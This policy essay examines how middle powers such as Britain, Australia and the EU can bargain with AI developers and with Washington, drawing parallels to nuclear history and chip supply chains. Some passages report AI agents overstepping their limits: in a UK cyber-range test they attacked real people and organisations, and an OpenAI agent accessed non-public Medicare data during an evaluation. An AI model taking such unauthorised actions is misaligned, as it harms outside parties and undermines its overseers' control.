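The institute's best-known test of 2026 went wrong. From 25 to 28 July, its staff gave seven models a total of 122 attempts at two cyber ranges, sandboxed networks that mimic those of real companies (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). The models worked as agents, able to take a series of actions without a person approving each one.

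According to OpenAI's account of the incident, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The agents also had live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, but nobody had told them explicitly what else they could or could not do with it.

In 10 of the 122 attempts (about 8 per cent), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the Institute adds that the agents' attempts failed and that, to the best of its knowledge, no real-world harm resulted.

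These results apply to models running without their developers' filters, which are among their usual protections, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same product. The totals do not show that Mythos 5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, because that depends on how many attempts each model made. The runs do show that an agent with a narrow task and an open internet connection may attack outsiders to complete it, which a developer would want to know before selling such agents.

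The institute learned this by accidentally exposing real people to the agents, and it accepts that its vague instructions about internet access may have contributed. Many such accidents would weaken a body whose influence depends on its competence. OpenAI appears to have kept cooperating after this one, since the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before the company released it in September.

### What the firms and Washington gain

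Developers get free work from specialists who may find a weakness before criminals do. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute's testers had found. The institute's findings have therefore changed products, but that is far less influence than having a say over whether a model is released. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without a British test, so it evidently did not consider one necessary.

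A good relationship with London may also help the companies sell to governments. In October the British government announced $134 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. Reid reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered credits for using their models worth up to about twice that amount. The offer suggests that the companies value British cooperation, although the credits probably cost them less than their face value and the lab will come to rely on their products.

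Washington gets tests of American models that Britain pays for. As in 1949, it also gets a second opinion from people it does not employ. A second opinion is most useful when a result is surprising or a developer disputes it.

### Whether others could replace it

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is far smaller than Britain's institute. That gives Britain an advantage for now, but the United States could match the institute's budget by spending roughly $70 million more a year, far less than a single frontier developer spends. Hiring experienced testers would take longer than finding the money. The United States would therefore struggle to replace the institute within a month but could probably do so within two years, unless the institute's staff keep learning things that American testers don't.

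Private evaluators are a more immediate alternative. On 4 August, the day the institute disclosed its July runs, another outside tester reported similar behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). With a second tester available, a developer can drop the British test and still tell customers that outsiders have examined its model. The second tester does not make the institute redundant, because the two can check each other's results.

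Anthropic did something similar when it gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The institute's expertise did not earn it an exception, whereas British weapons scientists had done enough by 1958 to get Britain terms that no other ally received.

### Working without permission

British weapons scientists did not need American consent to do their work. After 1946 they built reactors, produced plutonium and tested bombs in Australia and the Pacific, and by the time the Americans wanted to talk again, the British knew far more than when talks had stopped. They could also learn from American tests. In 1954 RAF aircraft sampled the clouds from a series of American hydrogen bomb tests, and Norris thinks analysing the debris may have given British designers clues. The Americans had allowed those flights in return for taking part in British tests, but they could not have kept the debris out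 of the atmosphere.

An evaluator can test a closed model before release only if the company grants access. After release, it can pay to use the model like any other customer, but by then the model's filters are on and it is too late to influence the launch. Some models, including the Mythos series, never go on general sale.

Refusing testers access to models therefore damages their expertise. Penney's team became more skilled while the Americans refused to help, but testers who spend a year without the latest models know less and less about how those models fail, and have less to offer when access returns. The hold on the institute's access in the autumn of 2026 was probably too short to have this effect, but a longer one would weaken Britain's bargaining position just when it needed to negotiate.

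### Open models and shared methods

Defenders of the institute can reply that it can do much of its work without anyone's consent. Its staff can download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and test it for as long as they like. This gives them continuous practice and lets them assess Chinese open-weight models, which American officials also want to understand. As with the detection of the Soviet test in 1949, Britain helps an ally judge what a rival can do. But American testers can download the same model, whereas in 1949 Britain's location let it collect debris from air passing nearby. The skill also transfers imperfectly, because tests on an open model cannot reveal the faults of a stronger closed one.

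The institute also creates methods that others adopt. In May 2024 it published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which anyone can use for free. If developers and foreign agencies test models using the institute's methods, it influences what they look for even when it never sees the model. This influence is hard to trade, because once a method is public, an American agency can use it without giving Britain anything in return. Experienced staff, unpublished tests and results that only the institute can interpret give it more to bargain with.

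The partnerships with Canada and Norway show that other governments want this knowledge. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, commits the two countries to regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on compatible security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They can share sensitive reports through channels within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Britain and Canada first agreed to cooperate on this subject in May 2024, so the relationship has lasted through several generations of models.

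Norway's commitment is looser. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers agreed on 12 November to explore how the institute and AI Norway could work more closely, including by sharing good practice in security testing. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

Neither agreement says that Canada or Norway will adopt a British test, so both are better evidence of the institute's reputation than of the spread of its methods. The agreements could still make the institute harder to replace if the partners divided up the work and each became expert in something the Americans did not cover. Canada could also offer access to Cohere's models, but neither country can give British testers early access to the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

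## Bargaining with private firms as well as governments

An ally that wants early access to the next Anthropic or OpenAI model needs the company's agreement, and the American government can stop the company from giving it. When British Prime Minister Clement Attlee sought nuclear cooperation, he had to persuade only the American government. An ally must now persuade a company too, but companies want customers, building sites and political goodwill, which a middle power can supply.

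### One counterpart in 1946

Private companies did much of the work on the American bomb but owned almost none of it. DuPont, the chemical company, built and ran the wartime plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government owned both the plant and the plutonium. The 1946 Act continued this arrangement in peacetime. It let the Atomic Energy Commission hire companies to run its plants if they accepted frequent inspections and followed its security rules. General Electric took over Hanford in September 1946, and in 1950 DuPont agreed to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina, again for a one-dollar fee.

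DuPont knew how to build and run a plutonium plant, which was what Attlee most wanted to learn. But the company had no right to sell that knowledge, and its engineers would have risked prison by sharing it, so no British offer to DuPont would have achieved anything.

Companies gained a larger role under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed General Electric and Westinghouse to sell power reactors abroad once the buyer's government had signed a cooperation agreement with Washington that set the terms. AI developers, by contrast, had customers all over the world before Washington tried to decide which foreigners could use their models.

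### The three-party bargain

Frontier developers own their models, sell them abroad and answer to investors who expect sales to grow. A middle power can offer them business or threaten to take it away. Their home government can also reward or punish them, usually much more heavily. A simple inequality describes the developer's choice. It grants access when

G > p × L

G is what the developer gains from the middle power by agreeing instead of refusing, including any fine it avoids. L is what the developer loses if its home government penalises it for agreeing, and p is the chance of that penalty.

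Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let a Japanese government laboratory test a new model before release. The numbers here are invented. The developer expects the test to bring $50 million in Japanese contracts and free safety work. An American penalty of lost federal contracts and a delayed launch would cost it $1 billion.

| Invented situation | G | p | p × L | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
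| Washington shows no interest | $50 million | 2% | $20 million | Grant |
| The White House asks developers to make foreign testers wait | $50 million | 20% | $200 million | Refuse |
| Same request, but Japan offers a data-centre site worth $100 million | $150 million | 20% | $200 million | Refuse |
| Same request, but refusal carries an expected Japanese fine of $200 million | $250 million | 20% | $200 million | Grant |
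| American officials consent in writing | $50 million | 1% | $10 million | Grant |

Because L is so large, each percentage point of risk costs the developer $10 million, so a developer that stands to gain $50 million refuses once the risk passes 5 per cent. Japan can respond by making access more valuable to the developer or refusal more expensive. But in this example, getting American officials to agree works just as well and might require very little of Japan.

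The risk of a penalty rises when a model could help attackers, when the White House has made a specific request, or when the ally is already in a dispute with Washington. It falls when American testers have already finished their work, or when the ally can show that it will keep the model secure.

The Pentagon showed how large L can be in February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, doubts that any statute permitted such a broad ban, but contractors began switching to other suppliers anyway. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports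 that Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in California. In a parallel case, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge. A company can therefore lose business before a court decides whether the penalty was lawful.

No ally was involved in that dispute, but it probably affects how developers judge any later White House request. The dispute also shows a limit of the inequality, since Anthropic accepted a heavy penalty for the sake of two conditions that brought it no obvious revenue. Executives have convictions, and some would not accept even a small risk of a penalty that might ruin the company. The inequality also leaves out Washington's ability to retaliate against the ally instead of the developer, for example through tariffs.

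### European market law

The European Union has the strongest legal means of raising G. Its AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion.

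The office first used its powers within a month, when it sent two sets of requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, independent evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right because his company represents AI providers in the EU and saw the process directly.

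When Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv about the requests in August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), she did not name the companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily given the EU AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations, but the office had judged the documents insufficient. The Commission could therefore use its legal powers to ask again, which Britain's AI Security Institute cannot do.

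Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by 11 October the Commission had not found any company in breach and was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq notes that the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are inadequate. This is the most valuable part of the law for a middle power because it gives a foreign authority a legal right to test an American model.

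That right has limits. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. A developer can also keep a model out of the European market, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5.1 by giving it only to American organisations. And Washington can order a model withheld from all foreigners, as it did in June. If the Commission demanded such a model, the developer would have to break either American or European law, and would probably comply with the American order and withdraw the product from Europe. The AI Act therefore gives Europe most influence over models that developers want to sell there and Washington allows them to sell.

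The prospect of regulation may also have encouraged some voluntary offers. In May 2026, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its cybersecurity tools, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*. A month earlier, the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large search engine under another European law, which would bring stricter duties. OpenAI was also promoting its products to European governments, so the offer can't be attributed to the law alone. A Commission spokesman also put pressure on Anthropic by publicly contrasting it with OpenAI. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without discussing access.

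### OpenAI before Australia's parliament

Australia had no such law when an OpenAI agent entered one of its government health websites. While searching for answers during an evaluation on 18 June 2026, the agent reached non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the agent had not reached personal health records.

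A parliamentary committee already studying AI called OpenAI to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to attend and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach, and Kwon said Altman had not known of it then, although others in the company had (LBC, *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

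The scrutiny seems to have changed how OpenAI behaves. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the company had reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is OpenAI's own account, but the state government could easily have contradicted it. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a law on reporting such breaches.

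This was an easy case in terms of the inequality. OpenAI wanted to recover public trust in a country where it planned to expand, and Washington had no apparent reason to punish it for apologising or reporting breaches faster. A request for early access to a model would have been a harder test, but Australia did not make one.

Australia may soon impose legal duties on frontier AI companies. On 10 November the government announced plans to require those operating in the country to allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and meet four other duties, which a new regulator would enforce. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) stresses that these are only proposals, as the government had not defined a frontier AI company, set the penalties or published a bill. An internal review also suggested making it a crime for companies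 to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The committee's final report goes further on evaluation. It envisages outside evaluators working within AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models elsewhere could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then have a legal claim to access that Britain has only with companies' consent. But Australia is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer under American pressure might withhold a model from Australian customers rather than comply.

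### Sites and power for data centres

Australia also has land and energy that developers want. LBC reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance for large data centres that other companies would build, with OpenAI and Anthropic as the main buyers of computing capacity. In October the parliamentary committee proposed that, as a condition of training frontier models in Australia, companies give the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, early access to new models (UA.News, *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*).

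This condition suits a middle power well, because its government can grant or refuse planning permission without asking Washington. The site is also valuable to a company short of power and computing capacity. The host has the most influence before it grants approval, but it keeps some afterwards because the owner cannot move a finished data centre.

Australia also wants the investment, which weakens its bargaining position. *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the country's cyber chief had been urging Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models there. Australia will therefore struggle to convince companies that it would turn them away, especially when they can choose other countries with cheap power. A condition on hosting would be easier to enforce if several possible host countries adopted it.

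So far the proposal has produced no access. The final report repeats it among 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law. The report also proposes a licensing system for large data centres, and the committee wants the government to consider reserving some of their computing capacity for public uses. The Australian Academy of Science, in *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, complains that the report has no concrete plan for sharing the economic gains, and suggests a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators. The levy would raise money for public computing, but it would make Australia a less attractive site and so weaken its case for early access.

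### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain has legal authority over its offices and staff there, but this has not given the government much say over its models. In the best-known British action involving the company, the Information Commissioner's Office found in 2017 that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for kidney disease. The regulator took action against the trust, which was legally responsible for the records, and not against DeepMind.

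Britain could pass a law requiring any company with a major research site in the country to submit new models for testing. The law would have more force against DeepMind than against Anthropic, because DeepMind could not quickly move a large research staff. But Alphabet, DeepMind's American parent, could gradually place new projects in California and would still have to obey American orders. British ministers also want DeepMind to keep hiring in London.

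A government's authority over a company is most useful before a foreign buyer owns it. UK ministers have been able to block the sale of British AI companies on national security grounds since 2022, but Google had bought DeepMind eight years earlier. The power could help only with a future British company that came close to the frontier.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain did better by offering DeepMind's American competitors a partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the lab will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of government money, working on vaccines as well as detection. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to "its most capable relevant models". Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, along with model access and technical support. Google DeepMind, which is under the most direct British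 authority of the three, made the weakest promise about access. It committed its scientists to research collaborations, but said only that it "will look to provide" access to its best models.

The two American companies had reasons beyond future sales to agree. They gain a public health project to cite while governments investigate their agents. Competition probably also helped, since neither would have wanted the other to be the laboratory's only supplier. Attlee could not have set General Electric against DuPont in this way. Washington also has less reason to object to vaccine research than to foreign governments using a model that finds software vulnerabilities, so p is probably low.

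The access is narrow relative to the sums involved. Laboratory staff will use the models for biology, but the deal does not give the AI Security Institute a right to test them before release. The companies decide which models are "relevant", and the announcement does not say what happens if one of them withdraws. An American order could also override the promise. Even so, the deal gives British scientists named suppliers and a public commitment that the companies would be embarrassed to break.

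### Project Glasswing and the choice of partners

OpenAI's Daybreak programme resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both let chosen organisations that defend important systems find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models. An allied bank or power company on either partner list could receive a model that its government had no treaty right to. For a junior partner, this was the clearest example of a company providing access by a route that did not exist in 1946.

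In July 2026 the American government began to take over decisions about which companies and organisations could have the latest models, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), drawing on the same report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. A White House official denied this in a statement relayed in Mail.ru's *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, saying that decisions on the timing and scale of releases remained entirely with the companies and that cooperation on testing was voluntary.

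Both accounts may be partly true. The administration may have no formal power to approve releases, but a company that has seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic has good reason to treat a suggestion as an instruction. The restricted release of Mythos 5.1 and the September request about British testers fit the anonymous sources' account better than the denial.

An ally that wants an organisation added to an approved list also has to know who decides and on what grounds. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes great demand for membership of the government's "trusted partner" programme and confusion about how it works. When Anthropic chose its own partners, an ally could at least put its case to the company.

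### Whether firms give allies a second door

The case for bargaining with companies as well as governments is that companies have given allies things that Washington had not arranged. OpenAI offered its cybersecurity tools to the EU, and Britain obtained credits and model access for its laboratory. The companies also differ from each other. British testers saw GPT-6 Astra before its release but not Mythos 5.1, although OpenAI may have allowed its test before the White House made its request. If Washington decided everything, allies would gain little from approaching the companies, but the record since May shows that they have gained something.

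Gupta takes the opposite view, arguing that AI companies answer to their home states and that foreign customers have no comparable standing. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in an American court, but a foreign military that lost access to Anthropic's models would have no such recourse. Gupta also notes that Planet Labs, an American satellite company, withheld images of Iran and the surrounding region in 2026 at the White House's request. Using several American suppliers offers little protection against this, because the same government can make such a request to all of them.

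Companies can also refuse an ally for reasons of their own. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, decided not to activate service near Crimea, and Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to attack Russian ships. Ukraine could not make him change his mind. In 1946 a British minister could at least complain that an American president had broken his word, but an ally has no broken promise to complain about when a company never promised access.

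On the evidence up to early December 2026, the US government has the final say over the models it considers most dangerous, especially in the weeks around a release. Companies have more freedom over almost everything else allies want from them, including incident reports, ordinary commercial access, research partnerships and the location of data centres. This boundary can move quickly because it depends on what American officials are worried about; Fable 5, for example, was an ordinary commercial product until the June directive.

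A middle power should therefore negotiate directly with companies for the things the US government is unlikely to contest, and make its own permits and contracts conditional on getting them. Early access to the strongest models requires agreement from both the company and the US government. A company's promise of access would be much more secure if the US government stated in writing that it does not object and how long any security review may delay a foreign tester. The government could still change its mind, but the company could cite the statement when honouring its promise, and the middle power would know how long it might have to wait.

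## Controlling chips compared with controlling fissile material

Many countries can host an AI developer's data centre, but very few can supply the machines, materials and memory needed for its chips, and several of those few are middle powers. Belgium was in a similar position in 1944, when a mine in its Congo colony produced the richest uranium ore in the world. Belgium gained money and civil nuclear technology from the ore, but within about fifteen years uranium from other countries had made it dispensable. Today's chip suppliers are harder to replace than Belgium was, but they have less freedom to use that advantage because American law extends to their factories.

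### How inspectors account for fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment the main barrier to making weapons-usable uranium, because a plant has to separate isotopes with very similar chemical and physical properties. Inspectors can also measure how much fissile material a plant holds, which lets the IAEA check whether any has gone missing.

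The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission table gives 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The threshold for uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich it further. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) explains that these amounts allow for losses in conversion and manufacturing, so they are not the minimum that a bomb needs.

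The accounting works like a warehouse stocktake. If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 750 kg, it should have 250 kg left. If inspectors measure 247 kg, the missing 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity and may be measurement error. But at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An annual balance is too crude for such a plant, so inspectors add cameras and seals, take stock more often and use instruments inside the process line. An American statute reproduced on congress.wiki calls frequent stocktaking combined with built-in instruments near-real-time material accountancy.

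Some critics think the IAEA's thresholds are too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and the environmental group NRDC proposed cutting the IAEA's figures for weapons-usable material by a factor of about eight, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Moore points out that halving the plutonium threshold would require about twice as many inspections, which an underfunded agency would struggle to afford. Still, inspectors have had a stable target, since the 25 kg figure for highly enriched uranium dates from the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980.

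### What Belgium got for its ore

In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, accepted their terms that September in a letter published as *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador* (1944). Belgium promised ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. It also gave the two governments first refusal on all Congolese uranium during the contract and for ten years afterwards.

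In return, the United States and Britain would help the mining company, Union Minière, get the materials it needed to reopen the Shinkolobwe mine. If they ever used the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". Belgium agreed not to use the ore for energy itself without their consent.

Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust to the Chairman*, estimated that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 per cent of output from the countries then producing uranium. He thought the Soviet Union could exploit its own poor deposits only by completely disregarding the cost. Soviet planners were willing to do that, and they also took ore from Czechoslovakia and occupied Germany. The Soviet Union tested a bomb within four years, despite the Trust's near-total control of the market.

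Uranium gave its suppliers leverage over Washington. In 1947 the United States obtained 1,440 tons of uranium concentrates from the Congo, 137 tons from Canada and none from its own territory, according to The Conversation's *How a rich uranium mine thrust the Congo into the centre*. Britain also benefited, because from July 1946 it split new ore equally with the United States and received more than it could use. When American officials discussed how to get the surplus, Lovett warned that no British government would give up so important an asset for a sum of dollars that barely affected its financial crisis, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). About six weeks later, Britain gave up much of it anyway in the modus vivendi.

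Belgium bargained mainly over money. In its 1951 *Statement of the Position of the Government of Belgium* (Office of the Historian), it asked for a higher tax on uranium exports to help pay for its own atomic research. It argued that production costs were a fair basis for pricing easily replaced materials, but not the Congo's uranium, which was limited and had no substitute. By Union Minière's figures, American buyers were already paying $2 to $2.50 more per pound of oxide for ore from Colorado. The British and American governments were considering an increase worth about $2 million a year, and Belgium hoped for more.

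In November 1955, eleven years after Spaak's letter, Britain agreed to share information on civil reactors and to let Belgian staff work on the construction of Calder Hall, its first nuclear power station. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955) entitled Belgium to terms as good as those given to any other major uranium supplier outside the Commonwealth. Belgium also promised to do its best to get the British-American purchasing agency a first option on 90 per cent of Congolese and Belgian ore in 1956 and 1957, and on 75 per cent from 1958 to 1960.

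The United States also showed Belgium some favour. It let Belgium have 8 kg of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent for a test reactor, while Australia, Switzerland and the Netherlands could have 6 kg. According to an American summary of the agreements in ICAAD's document archive, the difference came from a political wish to show Belgium's preferred position.

But none of these agreements gave Belgium weapon designs or any say over how its customers used their bombs. The British agreement expressly excluded weapons and limited the uranium Britain would sell to 20 per cent enrichment. Supplying a scarce input helped Belgium in the civil field, where the buyers had little reason to refuse, but it had no visible effect on weapons, the area they most wanted to protect.

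### How new deposits ended the advantage

The buyers had always intended to use up the Congo's ore. According to minutes kept by the Office of the Historian, Groves said the Trust wanted to extract high-grade deposits as soon as possible and hoped to exhaust those in the Congo within ten years. Shipments from Shinkolobwe fell sharply after July 1952, when open-pit mining ended and the ore became poorer.

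Meanwhile, the American government was paying miners at home to find replacements. It paid bonuses for output and ore grade on top of the basic price, and helped cover the cost of developing mines and moving ore. According to Hansen's *Trends in Uranium Supply*, prospectors found more than 20,000 uranium occurrences in North America. World production peaked at 34,000 tonnes in 1959, from mines in South Africa, Canada and the United States. Better processing of low-grade uranium also reduced the advantage of the Congo's rich ore.

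The Congo supplied about nine-tenths of American uranium in 1947 and about three-quarters in 1951. By the late 1950s the United States no longer depended on it. Belgium lost the colony in 1960, and Union Minière sealed the mine with concrete. In 1975 the country, by then called Zaire, held 1,800 tonnes of the world's 1.08 million tonnes of known low-cost uranium reserves, less than 0.2 per cent.

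### Where the chip chain is concentrated

Making an AI chip depends on several companies that have few rivals. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC coats a disc of very pure silicon with a light-sensitive chemical. A machine from the Dutch company ASML then prints the finest patterns on it with extreme ultraviolet light, and other machines etch away the unwanted material. After many such rounds, TSMC or another company packages the finished processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.

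| Stage | Main suppliers | What a buyer could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet printing | ASML (Netherlands) | Older machines, with more steps and more faulty chips |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan) | Samsung or Intel, after redesigning the chip |
| Coating machines, light-sensitive chemicals, silicon discs | Tokyo Electron, JSR, Shin-Etsu and others (Japan) | A few rivals, after long testing |
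| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | Micron (United States) |
| Processor design | Nvidia (United States) | Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's chips |

ASML's position is stronger than Belgium's was. About a decade of generous payments to prospectors was enough for uranium buyers to find more ore. A rival to ASML would have to reproduce the work of thousands of specialised suppliers, including the German company that polishes the mirrors for ASML's machines. South Korea's position is weaker, because Micron already makes a competing product and could expand.

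Chips also wear out and become obsolete within several years. Plutonium and enriched uranium last for thousands of years, so a state with a stockpile could stop buying. An AI developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying chips, which gives suppliers repeated chances to bargain.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

American export rules apply to many goods that have never been in the United States. They can cover a foreign product if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts, usually 25 per cent, or if a factory made it with American technology or equipment. Officials call the second condition the foreign direct product rule, and the United States has applied it to advanced AI chips since October 2022.

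Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes a powerful AI chip for a designer in Singapore and sends it directly to Shenzhen. The shipment needs an American licence, even though it never passes through the United States, because the factory etched the chip with a machine from Applied Materials or Lam Research, both American companies. A factory that ignored the rule could lose access to American machines, software and repairs, and no leading chipmaker could operate for long without them.

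American law gave the United States no comparable control over a Belgian mine in the Congo, and Belgium had the legal right to sell or withhold the ore. The United States did prepare to protect its supply in other ways. The Conversation describes plans by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to seize parts of the Congo if Soviet forces occupied western Europe.

The allies still control exports under their own laws. The Dutch government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both restricted further kinds of chipmaking equipment. Both acted under American pressure, but their controls earned them an exemption when the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more equipment in December 2024. South Korea and Taiwan, which lacked similar controls, got no exemption, and the same package restricted sales of South Korean memory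 chips to China.

These examples all involve withholding goods from China, as Washington wanted. Withholding them from American companies would risk retaliation. American law can stop SK Hynix from selling memory to a Chinese customer but cannot make it sell to Nvidia, so Seoul could in principle restrict those sales, but Washington could then cut off the American machines in Korean factories. ASML has a similar weakness because it makes an essential part of its light source in San Diego.

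One middle power has tried to use chip materials to put pressure on another. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its licensing of three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. The companies found other suppliers and developed some substitutes, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023 after relations improved. Such a threat becomes less effective each time a government uses it, because customers prepare for the next one.

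### Smuggling and Chinese production

In the article cited earlier, AI Frontiers argues that AI has no input as easy to restrict as fissile material, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Court cases support the general point. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to matter to a single Chinese developer but a small fraction of a frontier developer's supply. The case is weak evidence of how many chips are smuggled in total, because investigators see only the shipments they catch.

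On the day of that announcement, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the American government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Those customers might now legally buy a chip that smugglers had risked prison to deliver. By contrast, no American president has sold weapons-grade uranium to a rival for a share of the price. Allies may give up sales to China to support a chip control that the United States later relaxes for money.

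China is also making more of its own chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces advanced processors for Huawei with older printing machines, which takes extra steps and produces more waste. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which generated the necessary light but had not yet produced a working chip. The prototype makes ASML's lead look less permanent. However, a working factory needs thousands of hours of reliable printing, and ASML took many years to get from prototypes to that stage.

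In 2025 there were few large alternatives to Nvidia. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) calculated that Huawei's latest chips and Amazon's own processors together amounted to nearly one-tenth of the previous year's growth in AI chips. Most of that growth therefore still came through Nvidia and its suppliers. The comparison with uranium suggests watching how fast such substitutes grow, because the Congo still supplied most American uranium in 1951 but lost its importance within a few years.

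### What suppliers get from Pax Silica

The United States has organised many of these suppliers into Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs for AI. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore signed the first declaration with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The EU joined on 25 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By October the group had 24 signatories, and Taiwan took part without signing, according to The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026).

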